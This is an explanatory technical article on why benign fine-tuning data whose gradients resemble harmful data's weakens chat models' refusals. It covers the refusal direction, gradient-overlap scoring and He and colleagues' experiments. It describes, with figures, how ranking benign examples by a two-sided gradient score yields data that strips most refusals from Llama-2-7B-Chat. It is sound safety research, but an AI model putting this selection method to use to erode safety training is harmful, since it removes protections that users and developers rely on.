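# Why fine-tuning data whose gradients resemble those of harmful data weakens a language model's refusals

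## Refusals, fine-tuning and the effect to be explained

A chat model is a language model that its developer has trained to answer requests and to decline some of them. Many users then train the model a little further on their own examples, so that it writes in a house style or handles one kind of task better. This further training, called fine-tuning, can weaken the model's refusals. Harmful examples can have this effect, as expected, and so can benign data, meaning fine-tuning examples with no harmful request and no harmful answer, though to a lesser degree. Some benign examples do far more damage than others, and the most damaging tend to be those that move the model's parameters in much the same direction as openly harmful examples would. What inside the model explains this link is an open problem.

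### How a chat model learns to refuse

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. After this stage, the model continues a harmful request much as it would continue any other text. Developers then train it for the chat role, starting with supervised fine-tuning on requests paired with good answers, which for harmful requests are refusals. Preference training then raises the probability of answers that human raters prefer and lowers the probability of those they reject. The two common methods are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimisation (DPO). Llama-2-7B-Chat, which many early experiments on this subject used, went through supervised fine-tuning and repeated rounds of RLHF on safety data.

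The model receives the request inside a chat template, which includes a few fixed tokens that mark where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. At the template's last token, the model computes a probability for every possible first token of its answer. Tokens that begin a refusal get nearly all of that probability if the request is about robbing a bank, and almost none if it is about cooking pasta. The same parameters produce both outcomes, with no separate filter, so training on recipes can change how the model responds to the request about robbing a bank.

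### What one step of fine-tuning does

Fine-tuning makes the answers in a dataset more probable. For a request $x$ with an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens, the loss of a model with parameters $\theta$ is

$$\ell(x,y;\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Each term is small where the model already gave the token a high probability and large where it gave the token a low one. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \ell$ is the list of changes, one per parameter, that would raise this loss fastest. A training step goes the opposite way:

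$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta\, \nabla_\theta \ell(x,y;\theta).$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the length of the step. In practice, the training program averages the gradient over a batch of examples, and common optimisers such as AdamW rescale it for each parameter before applying it. One pass through the dataset is called an epoch. When the data is benign, no term of the loss involves a harmful request, so any change in the model's refusals is a side effect of updates that make the answers in the dataset more likely.

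Full fine-tuning updates every parameter. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves each original weight matrix $W$ fixed and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product it adds, so that the model computes with $W + BA$. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 entries and a rank of 16, LoRA trains 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million. This saving makes LoRA popular, but it does not prevent fine-tuning from weakening refusals.

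### The discovery

The finding that benign data weakens refusals goes back to Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service and Llama-2-7B-Chat on their own machines, updating all of Llama's parameters. Their benign data came from three widely used collections: Alpaca, some 50,000 instructions with answers written by an OpenAI model; Dolly, about 15,000 examples written by Databricks employees; and LLaVA-Instruct, conversations about images. They removed 1,902 safety-related examples from Alpaca and 387 from Dolly. They trained for one epoch and used the officially recommended settings for Llama.

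Qi and colleagues tested the models on 330 harmful requests they had written, 30 for each of 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit. This set is now called HEx-PHI. GPT-4 graded every answer from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers reported the share of answers that scored 5. This is one version of the harmful compliance rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers instead of refusing. Many papers call that rate the attack success rate (ASR).

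| Model | Benign data | Before | After one epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

For comparison, five epochs on 100 openly harmful examples took the two models to 91.8% and 80.0%. Benign data had a much smaller effect, though the gap depends on the training settings. With a higher learning rate and smaller batches, Alpaca alone brought Llama-2-7B-Chat to 46.4%. Qi and colleagues suggested two possible causes but tested neither. The model might forget its safety training as it learns something new, or training for helpfulness might conflict with training for harmlessness.

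The effect persists in chat models newer than those of 2023. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight such models, and harmful compliance rose by at least 10 percentage points in 84 of them. The result depended heavily on the training data. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct explained how to rob a bank after 200 LoRA steps on Alpaca, but still declined after the same amount of training on school mathematics problems. Training on Alpaca raised harmful compliance in all 21 LoRA runs on the seven models of conventional design, by a median of 22 points. Training on the mathematics problems or a set of medical exam questions mostly left compliance within a few points of where it started, with the exception of OLMo-2-13B after the mathematics problems.

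Neither LoRA nor full fine-tuning is clearly safer. In Qi and colleagues' tests on Alpaca, LoRA weakened Llama-2-7B-Chat's refusals more than full fine-tuning did (25.2% against 16.1%). Cao and colleagues found the reverse in Llama-3.1-8B, with 34 to 59% after LoRA and 54 to 84% after full fine-tuning on the same three datasets. Both comparisons also changed the learning rate, so they cannot isolate the effect of the fine-tuning method.

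In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) had a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, answer the questions in Dolly and Alpaca, then fine-tuned it on its own answers. Harmful compliance rose far less than when they trained it on the datasets' original answers. The damage therefore depends on the answers differing from what the model would have written, not only on the mechanics of fine-tuning. The loss formula predicts this, because the gradients average out to zero over answers sampled from the model's own distribution.

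### How firm the numbers are

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, write the harmful compliance rate over a set $\mathcal{H}$ of harmful requests as

$$\text{ASR}(\theta) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{H}|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{H}} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{Judge}(\text{answer to } x) = \text{unsafe}\big],$$

and add that a well-aligned model should score near zero. Not every released model does: Cao and colleagues measured 24.3% for Ministral-8B before any fine-tuning. The formula also leaves open what the judge is, and this matters more than one might think.

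The simplest way to detect a refusal is to search the answer for stock refusal phrases and count it as compliance if none appear. This is the usual method with AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful instructions that Zou and colleagues published in 2023. It makes mistakes in both directions. When asked for a scientific-looking article tying vaccines to autism, one of Qi and colleagues' models wrote an article concluding that there is no link, which was counted as compliance. Another answer gave real help with smuggling but was counted as a refusal because it contained the word "illegal". A language model that reads the request and the answer together does better. When classifying answers as harmful or not, GPT-4 agreed with human annotators at a Cohen's kappa of 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

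The two methods can give different figures for the same model. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo's measured rate of harmful answers to the 330 requests was 44.6% with the phrase list and 31.8% with GPT-4 as judge. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, the rate was 16.1% with Qi and colleagues' requests and judge, and 5.2% with AdvBench and the phrase list.

Results also vary by chance. Fraser and colleagues repeated each fine-tuning run five times, changing only the random seed, and in the most extreme case the resulting models complied with between 73 and 82% of harmful requests. In Cao and colleagues' grid, three seeds of the same model and dataset differed by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26. Studies also disagree about the effect of longer training. Qi and colleagues saw GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate fall from 31.8 to 23.0% between one and five epochs of Alpaca, whereas in Fraser and colleagues'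 runs it rose or stayed level. A gap of a few points between two datasets, each tried once, is therefore weak evidence that one weakens refusals more than the other.

### The refusal direction

Explanations of the effect need some account of where refusal sits in the model. A transformer, the type of network behind these models, works through a text in layers. At each token position it keeps a running vector, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output:

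$$h^{(l+1)} = h^{(l)} + a^{(l)} + m^{(l)}.$$

Here $a^{(l)}$ is the output of layer $l$'s attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and $m^{(l)}$ is the output of its feed-forward block (the MLP), which processes each position separately. Because the layers only add, whatever an early layer adds along a direction in this space stays available to later layers unless one of them adds a component in the opposite direction.

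Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a direction of this kind that controls refusal. They ran each model on a set $\mathcal{H}$ of harmful requests and a set $\mathcal{B}$ of harmless ones, recorded the residual stream at the template tokens, just before the answer begins, and subtracted one mean from the other:

$$r = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{H}|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{H}} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|\mathcal{B}|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{B}} h(x).$$

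This vector is the refusal direction. Each combination of layer and template token gives a candidate vector. The researchers kept the one that controlled refusal best on another set of requests while changing other behaviour least.

Arditi and colleagues then intervened in 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters. In one experiment, they removed the component along $r$ from the residual stream at every layer and position. The models stopped refusing most harmful requests, and a separate safety classifier confirmed that the answers were now unsafe. In the other experiment, they added $r$ while the models read harmless requests, and the models refused them. They had selected $r$ for its effect on refusal, so some effect was expected, but it is surprising that a single direction was enough in every model. They also showed that a fixed edit to the weights has the same effect as removing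 the direction while the model runs. Fine-tuning changes only the weights, so it could in principle do something similar by accident.

Arditi and colleagues call the vector the "refusal direction" because of what it does, and they leave open whether it represents refusal, harm or something with no tidy description. Wollschläger and colleagues later found whole cones of directions that can each control refusal, according to the summary in *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals for safety and for lack of ability, and reports a distinct direction for each. However, steering a model along any of them produced a similar trade-off between refusing more harmful requests and refusing more harmless ones. Other researchers distinguish a model's internal representation of a request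 as harmful from its tendency to refuse it.

### The question

Qi and colleagues warned that someone might search for the benign data that does the most damage. In *What is in Your Safe Data?*, He, Xia and Henderson (2024) searched for such data in order to understand it. Fine-tuning on 100 benign examples that they picked by gradient overlap with harmful data weakened refusals far more than fine-tuning on 100 random ones. Gradient overlap is the inner product or cosine similarity between the gradients of two examples or sets of examples. It predicts damage to some degree, but in one version of their ranking the lowest-scoring examples did about as much harm as the highest. Does overlap with harmful data predict damage because it reflects pressure on an internal structure that carries refusal? An example puts pressure on such a structure if a training step on it would change the structure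 in a way that makes refusal less likely.

One candidate is the refusal direction. Certain benign answers may train the model to treat harmful requests more like harmless ones just before it starts to write. Another is a limited set of safety-critical weights or layers, where changes harm refusal more than other abilities. Fine-tuning may also mainly affect the first few tokens of the answer, where safety training seems to have had most of its effect. The rival to all three is the curvature of the loss, meaning how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters move, which could weaken refusals over many steps even if the first step did not. The first three candidates are compatible, since weights produce the refusal direction and the model's state at the template's last token determines the first word, so evidence for one is often partial evidence for the related ones.

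The literature makes three claims about these structures, and each needs different evidence. The first is that a structure carries refusal in the aligned model, before any fine-tuning. This can be tested by intervening on the structure and observing the model's answers, as Arditi and colleagues did. The second is that benign fine-tuning changes the structure, which requires measuring it before and after. Cao and colleagues did this for the refusal direction, but they expressly leave open whether the change causes the loss of refusals or only accompanies it. The third is that the overlap score works because of the structure, which does not follow from the first two claims even if both are true.

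Suppose the harmful examples in a comparison all answer in numbered steps. The gradients of benign examples in numbered steps will then overlap with theirs, largely through parameters that govern formatting. Suppose also that training on such answers happens to weaken the refusal direction. In that case, the direction carries refusal, fine-tuning changes it, and the score identifies the damaging examples, but it does so by measuring similarity in formatting. This is plausible because He and colleagues' selections were full of lists and bullet points.

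The overlap is an inner product, and therefore a sum, so researchers can in principle split it into one part from parameter changes that affect the structure and another from all other changes. If the overlap predicts damage because it reflects changes to the structure, the first part should predict the damage about as well as the whole overlap does, and the second should predict little of it. Most of the extra harm from high-overlap examples should also disappear when training holds the structure fixed.

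## What the overlap of two gradients measures

The overlap between the gradients of a benign example and a harmful one estimates how much a single small training step on the benign example would lower the loss on the harmful one. This overlap is not defined in terms of refusal, but simple algebra separates the part due to the refusal direction from the rest.

### From one training step to an inner product

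Let $z$ be a benign example, $z'$ a harmful request paired with a harmful answer, and $g(z)=\nabla_\theta \ell(z;\theta)$ the gradient of the loss on $z$. When the parameters change slightly, the loss on $z'$ changes by roughly the slope for each parameter times that parameter's change, added up over all parameters:

$$\ell(z';\theta_{\text{new}}) \approx \ell(z';\theta) + \langle g(z'),\, \theta_{\text{new}}-\theta\rangle.$$

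A training step on $z$ changes the parameters by $-\eta\, g(z)$. Putting this into the formula gives

$$\ell(z';\theta) - \ell(z';\theta_{\text{new}}) \approx \eta\,\langle g(z),\, g(z')\rangle.$$

A training step on $z$ lowers the loss on the harmful answer $z'$ by about the learning rate times the overlap. In a model with only two parameters, if $g(z)=(3,1)$ and $g(z')=(2,-1)$, the overlap is $6-1=5$, and a step at a learning rate of 0.01 lowers the loss on $z'$ by about 0.05. The change to the second parameter raises that loss, but the change to the first lowers it by more. If the overlap is negative, the step makes the harmful answer less probable.

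Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, built a method called TracIn on this approximation. TracIn adds up $\eta\,\langle g(z), g(z')\rangle$ over every training step that used $z$, using the model's parameters at that step. The total estimates how much training on $z$ changed the model's final loss on $z'$. To test the approximation, they trained a small network on handwritten digits and found a correlation of 0.978 between the predicted and actual changes in loss at each step.

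*LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) adapted the method to language models, using it to pick the 5% of about 270,000 instruction examples that would best teach a particular skill. In a simplified version of LESS, He and colleagues look for examples that would best teach harmful compliance instead. They compute gradients only once, before fine-tuning begins.

### What the formula leaves out

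The formula covers one training step. Over a longer run, the parameters change, and so do the gradients. Garima and colleagues saw this in an image classifier, where they found mislabelled pictures of different animals and vehicles depending on which stage of training the gradients came from. Xia and colleagues selected worse data when they skipped a short warm-up run before computing gradients, and He and colleagues do not use a warm-up run.

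Some evidence suggests that early gradients stay informative as training continues. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports that the pattern of similarities between examples changes in size during fine-tuning but keeps nearly the same direction. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the measured similarity between harmful requests and harmless requests that sound harmful stayed fairly level while models were trained to refuse. Both papers measured how strongly two inputs are coupled through the parameters, which is only one factor in the overlap. The other is the model's error on each answer, which shrinks as the model learns that answer.

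The formula also omits every term beyond the first. The largest omitted term depends on the curvature of the loss and grows with the square of the step size.

The inner product of two gradients also assumes plain gradient descent, but fine-tuning usually uses Adam, which divides a running average of each parameter's gradient by a running measure of its size. At the first step, this division leaves only the sign of each gradient entry, so every parameter moves by the same amount, however large or small its gradient. The correct first-order estimate for that step is therefore $\eta\,\langle \operatorname{sign} g(z), g(z')\rangle$, not $\eta\,\langle g(z), g(z')\rangle$. LESS accounts for this by using Adam's actual update for $z$, whereas He and colleagues use the plain gradient.

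The contribution of each training example can differ greatly between plain gradient descent and Adam. In *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026) estimated these contributions by retraining a model many times on random subsets of its data. Contributions under the two optimizers had a correlation of only 0.06. Scores based on plain gradients had a correlation with contributions under Adam of 0.74 in one comparison and 0.11 in another, while scores that followed Adam's update rule exceeded 0.99. None of this work concerned refusal, so it is unclear how many of He and colleagues' rankings would change.

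The last omission matters most here because the formula predicts the loss on particular harmful answers, and a lower loss need not mean fewer refusals, as He and colleagues point out. Suppose a model gives a refusal token a probability of 0.99 and the token "1" a probability of 0.0001. If training raises "1" to 0.01 and lowers the refusal token to 0.97, the loss on a harmful answer that opens with "1" falls by 4.6, a large drop for one token. A model that always picks the most likely token will still refuse. Lu and colleagues observed a similar hidden shift, but toward refusal. When they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to refuse harmful requests, its probability of refusing an ordinary request about hurricanes rose to about 10% early in training, although the quality of its answers did not decline.

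The loss can also fall for reasons unrelated to refusal. A model that gets better at continuing numbered lists will have a lower loss on the later tokens of a harmful numbered list, even if it would never start such a list itself.

### Splitting the overlap by layer and position

An inner product over all parameters is the sum of the inner products over each layer's parameters, so the overlap splits exactly into one contribution from each layer.

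Within a layer, most parameters sit in weight matrices. Such a matrix turns an input vector $a_t$ at token position $t$ into an output $s_t = W a_t$. Let $\delta_t = \partial \ell/\partial s_t$ be the error vector, which shows how the loss would respond to a change in that output. The gradient for the matrix is then

$$\nabla_W \ell = \sum_t \delta_t\, a_t^{\top},$$

and the contribution of this matrix to the overlap of $z$ and $z'$ is

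$$\sum_{t}\sum_{t'} (\delta_t\cdot\delta'_{t'})\,(a_t\cdot a'_{t'}).$$

Garima and colleagues derived the product form for a single position, and *Dr. Post-Training* (2026) uses the version summed over positions. The product form has so far been used mainly to save memory. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024) named it the "ghost dot-product" because it gives the overlap without forming the gradients. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, one pair of positions takes two inner products of length 4,096 instead of one of length 16.8 million.

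In this formula, a pair of positions adds to the overlap only if both the inputs and the errors are similar. Two examples on the same topic contribute nothing if their errors point in unrelated directions. If the inputs are similar but the errors are opposite, the contribution is negative. At the template's last token, every example has the same token in the same role, so the inputs there are probably similar whatever the requests are about, and the contribution depends on how similar the errors are.

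Token positions in both the request and the answer contribute to the gradient. The loss covers only answer tokens, but those tokens attend to the request, so backpropagation also carries the error to the request positions. Splitting the gradient by position therefore does not cleanly separate what a request is about from how the answer begins.

In some layers, the overlap of two gradients measures quite superficial similarities. The embedding layer stores one vector per token of the vocabulary, and an example has a gradient only for the tokens it contains. As *Auditing Information Disclosure During LLM-Scale Gradient Descent Using Gradient Uniqueness* (2025) points out, two examples therefore overlap in this layer only where they share tokens. An overlap computed over all parameters thus partly measures shared vocabulary.

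In the usual LoRA setup, the matrix $B$ starts at zero, so the matrix $A$ has no gradient at the first step and the whole overlap comes from $B$. Each term is still an error overlap times an input overlap, but the inputs first pass through $A$.

### The share along the refusal direction

Two matrices in each layer write straight into the residual stream: the output matrix of the attention block and the last matrix of the MLP. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) edits exactly these two in order to put a refusal direction back into a fine-tuned model. Their outputs are vectors in the residual stream, and so are their error vectors, which means that the refusal direction $r$ lives in the same space. With $\hat r$ as the refusal direction scaled to length 1 and $\delta_\perp$ as whatever remains of $\delta$ once its component along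 $\hat r$ is gone, the error overlap splits into

$$\delta_t\cdot\delta'_{t'} = (\delta_t\cdot\hat r)(\delta'_{t'}\cdot\hat r) + \delta_{\perp,t}\cdot\delta'_{\perp,t'}.$$

Multiplying each term by the input overlap and adding up over positions and layers gives two numbers, a refusal-direction part and a remainder.

The refusal-direction part corresponds closely to what it means for an example to put pressure on that direction. After one training step on $z$, the output of such a matrix for an input $a'$ from a harmful request changes along $\hat r$ by

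$$-\eta\sum_t (\delta_t\cdot\hat r)(a_t\cdot a').$$

If this is negative, the step weakens the refusal signal that the matrix produces for that request. The refusal-direction part of the overlap is the same sum without the factor $-\eta$, weighted by $\delta'\cdot\hat r$, the sensitivity of the harmful answer's loss to that signal. This sensitivity should be positive in an aligned model, because more refusal makes a complying answer less likely. If it is, a benign example that lowers the refusal signal adds to the overlap.

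The first candidate explanation can then be tested by measuring what share of the overlap lies along the refusal direction. In a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, the shares along any full set of perpendicular directions average 1/4,096, or about 0.024%, so even a 1% share along the refusal direction would be about 40 times the average. A share can also be negative or exceed 100%, because the part along the refusal direction and the remainder can have opposite signs.

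No published study appears to have measured this share for He and colleagues' score. The closest work is on the opposite problem, models that refuse harmless requests. In *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026) study how safety training on harmful requests changes a model's preference between refusing and answering a harmless one. They split the first-order change into a part inside a "refusal subspace" and a part outside it, and show that the preference for refusing rises whenever the inside part is positive and larger than the magnitude of the outside part. But they build the subspace from the strongest common directions among the gradients of harmful requests paired with refusals. It therefore contains everything those examples share, including the stock wording of refusals, and cannot isolate the refusal direction.

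In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Amiri (2026) estimate how the task gradient would shift the model's internal state for a harmful request, then compute what fraction of the shift's length lies within a small set of refusal directions. This fraction rose sharply as they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ten harmful examples. However, it is a share of the update rather than of the gradient overlap between two examples, and the fine-tuning data was harmful.

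Even if someone measured the refusal direction's share of the overlap and found it small, the direction could still matter, because removing it alone stops most refusals. But a score that adds that share to the rest of the overlap would then mostly reflect the rest.

The split has limits even as a measurement. In Llama-2-7B, the two writing matrices hold about 31% of each layer's weights. The other matrices affect the refusal signal only indirectly, by changing the inputs to these two. The split's remainder may also contain another kind of refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* concludes that the usual direction, computed from refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones, is specific to that contrast rather than a general axis of refusal. A low share would therefore be weaker evidence against a role for refusal in general than against a role for this direction.

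### The two-sided score

Overlap with harmful examples alone turned out to rank benign data badly, so He and colleagues added a second reference point. They averaged the gradients of ten harmful requests paired with harmful answers to get the harmful anchor $\bar g_{\text{harm}}$. For the safe anchor $\bar g_{\text{safe}}$ they kept the requests and replaced the answers with refusals, some in a fixed formula and some in varied wording. The two-sided score of a benign example is its overlap with the first minus its overlap with the second:

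$$S(z) = \langle g(z),\bar g_{\text{harm}}\rangle - \langle g(z),\bar g_{\text{safe}}\rangle = \langle g(z),\ \bar g_{\text{harm}}-\bar g_{\text{safe}}\rangle.$$

By the first-order formula, $\eta S(z)$ is the fall in loss on the harmful answers minus the fall in loss on the refusals. Since the loss is a negative log-probability, this equals the change in

$$\log p(\text{harmful answer}) - \log p(\text{refusal}),$$

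averaged over the ten requests. The two-sided score thus comes closer to the quantity of interest than the one-sided overlap does. A benign example that makes every kind of answer more fluent lowers both losses and gains little.

Much of what the two anchors share cancels in the difference $\bar g_{\text{harm}}-\bar g_{\text{safe}}$. The model processes text from left to right, so its internal states over the request are identical whichever answer follows. At those positions the inputs $a'$ are therefore the same in both anchors, and the anchors' contributions differ only in their error vectors. A benign example that shares only vocabulary or subject matter with the harmful requests overlaps with both anchors, so the subtraction removes most of that similarity.

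From the second answer token onward, the inputs also differ, because each includes the earlier tokens of a different answer. If the harmful answers are numbered steps and the refusals are prose, that difference in format still affects the score.

The first answer token shows the algebra at its simplest. Let $p'$ be the model's probabilities for that token on a harmful request, and let $e_k$ be a vector with a 1 for token $k$ and 0 for every other token. The gradient of the loss with respect to the logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities, is $p'-e_k$ when the answer opens with $k$. If harmful answers open with a complying token $c$ and refusals with a refusal token $\rho$, the anchor difference is

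$$(p'-e_c)-(p'-e_\rho) = e_\rho - e_c.$$

The model's own prediction drops out, leaving exactly the refusal token minus the complying token. For a benign example whose answer opens with $y$, and to whose prompt the model responds with probabilities $p$, the score at the logits is

$$(p-e_y)\cdot(e_\rho-e_c) = p_\rho - p_c + [y=c] - [y=\rho],$$

where each bracket is 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise.

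The probabilities in the following table are made up to illustrate the arithmetic. All the harmful answers begin with "1", and the refusal token has a probability of 0.01 on each benign prompt.

| Benign answer opens with | Model's probability for "1" | Score at the logits |
|---|---|---|
| "1" | 0.10 | 0.01 − 0.10 + 1 = 0.91 |
| "1" | 0.95 | 0.01 − 0.95 + 1 = 0.06 |
| "The" | 0.10 | 0.01 − 0.10 = −0.09 |
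| the refusal token | 0.10 | 0.01 − 0.10 − 1 = −1.09 |

An answer that opens with "1" scores high when the model gave that token a low probability, and close to zero when the model would have written it anyway. An answer that opens with "The" complies just as fully with its benign request, but its score is slightly negative. Training on "The" takes probability from all other tokens in proportion to their current probability, so "1", which is more probable than the refusal token, loses more. At this position, the score therefore detects answers that begin the way the harmful answers happen to begin, rather than compliance in general.

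If an aligned model already gives the refusal token a probability of 0.99 on the harmful requests, $p'$ is nearly $e_\rho$. The harmful anchor alone is then close to $e_\rho-e_c$ and yields almost the same scores, about 0.91 and −0.09. Subtracting the safe anchor changes little because refusals in the model's usual wording have almost no gradient at this token. The improvement that He and colleagues saw from the safe anchor must therefore come from refusals in unusual wording, later tokens, or the rescaling of gradients.

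*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) connects the token contrast to the refusal direction. The gradient at the last layer's state is the logit gradient carried back through the output matrix, so for refusals that all open with the same word, it points largely along that word's vector. Labunets found that training steps on first tokens shift the states of OLMo-2-1B-Instruct partly along the refusal direction, and that the sign of the shift depends on whether the target is a refusal. This is expected if the two-sided score detects pressure on that direction. However, the match is only partial, and the evidence comes from one small model.

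### Why researchers normalise the gradients

Short answers dominate the ranking when raw gradients are used. Xia and colleagues define an example's loss as the average over the tokens in its answer, so its gradient is an average of token gradients. These point in different directions and partly cancel, which makes the average shorter as the number of tokens grows. If token gradients were independent and equally long, a 4-token answer would have a gradient five times as long as a 100-token answer, and its overlap would be five times as large for the same agreement in direction. Xia and colleagues found that selecting by raw inner products favoured short examples and produced markedly worse models.

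The remedy is to divide each gradient by its length, which turns the inner product into the cosine

$$\cos(g,g') = \frac{\langle g,g'\rangle}{\lVert g\rVert\,\lVert g'\rVert}.$$

He et al. saw the same preference for short answers and used the same remedy. They also computed the loss over only the first 10 tokens of each answer, where they found the gradients most informative.

Normalisation discards a gradient's length, which shows how much an example would change the model. In the two rows for "1" in the table, if the remaining probability is spread thinly over many tokens, dividing by the length of $p-e_y$ turns 0.91 into 1.01 and 0.06 into 1.18. The answer that the model already expected now ranks slightly higher, even though the model would learn almost nothing from it. The exact cancellation in the anchor difference also fails when the harmful and safe gradients are divided by different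 lengths, because $p'$ no longer has the same weight in both.

### Whether a cosine of 0.05 is large

He et al. report an average cosine with harmful gradients of 0.05 for benign answers in list form and 0.01 for GSM8K, a dataset of school mathematics problems. Cosines range from −1 to 1, but whether values this small are negligible depends on the number of dimensions, because nearly all pairs of directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular. The cosine of two random directions in $n$ dimensions averages 0, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt n$.

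LESS compresses each gradient to 8,192 numbers by random projection, which puts the noise level at 0.011. A cosine of 0.05 is then about 4.5 standard deviations from zero, while 0.01 is within the noise for a single pair. Over all 6.7 billion parameters of Llama-2-7B, the noise level would be 0.000012 if gradients spread evenly across every dimension, and both cosines would be far above it. Real gradients do not spread evenly, so the actual noise level is higher. Chen and colleagues found that the gradients of harmful requests paired with refusals concentrate in a few directions. If gradients effectively varied in only 400 dimensions, chance alone would often produce a cosine of 0.05.

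Comparing against ordinary benign data avoids having to guess the number of dimensions. The random selections of He and colleagues averaged −0.0395, with a standard deviation of 0.0032 across five samples. The average for lists is 0.09 higher, or 28 standard deviations, and the average for GSM8K is 15 standard deviations higher. The standard deviation here is for averages over whole samples, and single examples vary more, but the difference between lists and random data is clearly not noise.

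To first order, a step on an example whose gradient has a cosine of 0.05 with the harmful gradient lowers the harmful loss 5% as much as an equally long step along the harmful gradient itself. Averaging over a batch can raise the cosine. If 20 such examples have gradients that are unrelated except for their shared component along the harmful gradient, the other components largely cancel in the average, and its cosine rises to 0.22. With 100 examples it reaches 0.45.

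Under the formula, the negative figure for random data implies that a step on typical benign data should make the harmful answers slightly less probable. Yet in He and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning on 100 random Alpaca examples raised harmful compliance from 0 to 13%. Either the terms the formula omits outweigh the first-order term for such data, or refusals weaken without those particular harmful answers becoming more likely.

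## Does data with higher overlap do more damage?

If overlap with harmful data predicts damage, then training on high-scoring benign examples should weaken refusals more than training on low-scoring ones. This was true of the two-sided score on most of the data that He and colleagues tried, but not of overlap with the harmful anchor alone. Later studies found that data with low overlap can also do serious damage, at least under aggressive training.

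### The selection experiment

He and colleagues removed harmful content and refusals from Alpaca and Dolly, then ranked the remaining examples using the gradients of Llama-2-7B-Chat. The ten requests in their harmful anchor were about illegal activities. They fine-tuned all of the model's parameters on the 100 top-ranked examples for five epochs, once with each of five random seeds. Each fine-tuned model answered the 520 AdvBench requests. GPT-3.5 graded the answers from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as harmful compliance. The table gives the average rate of harmful compliance over the five runs, with the standard deviation in brackets.

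| Fine-tuning data | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random examples | 13.0% (8.6) | 8.2% (5.0) |
| 100 highest by two-sided score | 66.5% (5.5) | 53.3% (17.4) |
| 100 lowest by two-sided score | 3.8% (1.3) | 17.5% (12.0) |
| 100 highest by overlap with the harmful anchor alone | 46.6% (17.2) | 4.9% (1.2) |
| 100 lowest by overlap with the harmful anchor alone | 53.1% (10.5) | 47.9% (16.1) |
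| 100 closest to harmful examples in hidden state | 71.0% (2.0) | 31.8% (6.0) |
| Whole dataset | 34.6% (9.2) | 44.8% (8.2) |

Before fine-tuning, the model complied with none of the requests. Fine-tuning on 100 openly harmful examples raised that to 65.8%, and the 100 Alpaca examples with the highest two-sided scores did about as much damage. The phrase-list method gives 95.8% for the Alpaca examples, so the model had almost stopped refusing, though many of its answers fell short of the top grade for harm. These 100 examples also did more damage than the whole dataset, but the comparison is rough because the runs on whole datasets lasted only one epoch and used larger batches.

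The result depends heavily on the anchor. When ten hate-speech requests replaced the ten about illegal activities, the top 100 Alpaca examples led to a rate of 40.2%. In a separate check, cutting the harmful anchor from ten examples to five lowered the rate for the top-ranked data from 54.8% to 17.1%. If the score measured pressure on a single mechanism behind all refusals, the choice of harmful requests should not matter this much. The drop with five examples, however, may only mean that an average over five gradients is too noisy.

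The selected examples also weaken refusals in models other than the one used to select them. He and colleagues fine-tuned three other chat models on the Alpaca examples they had picked with Llama-2-7B-Chat. Harmful compliance reached 61.8% in Llama-2-13B-Chat (against 28.8% with random examples), 43.3% in Llama-3-8B (against 25.9%) and 48.8% in Gemma-7B (against 34.2%). The increase over random selection was 53 points in the original model and between 15 and 33 in the others. The effect could transfer because of a trait of the text itself, such as list format, or because the examples affect a structure that all chat models share. Arditi and colleagues found a refusal direction in every model they examined, which is consistent with the second explanation.

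Another ranking needed less compute and used hidden states instead of gradients. It compared the model's last-layer state at the final token of each benign answer with the same state for the harmful examples. This worked slightly better than the gradient ranking on Alpaca but clearly worse on Dolly. On GSM8K it ranked the data backwards: the top 100 examples led to 18.3% and the bottom 100 to 47.3%. Hidden states may be less reliable because comparing them leaves out the errors, and in the product formula for overlap, similar inputs count only where the errors are similar too. But since gradients did no better than hidden states on Alpaca, the Alpaca result alone is weak evidence that the direction of the training update is what matters.

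### Overlap with the harmful anchor alone

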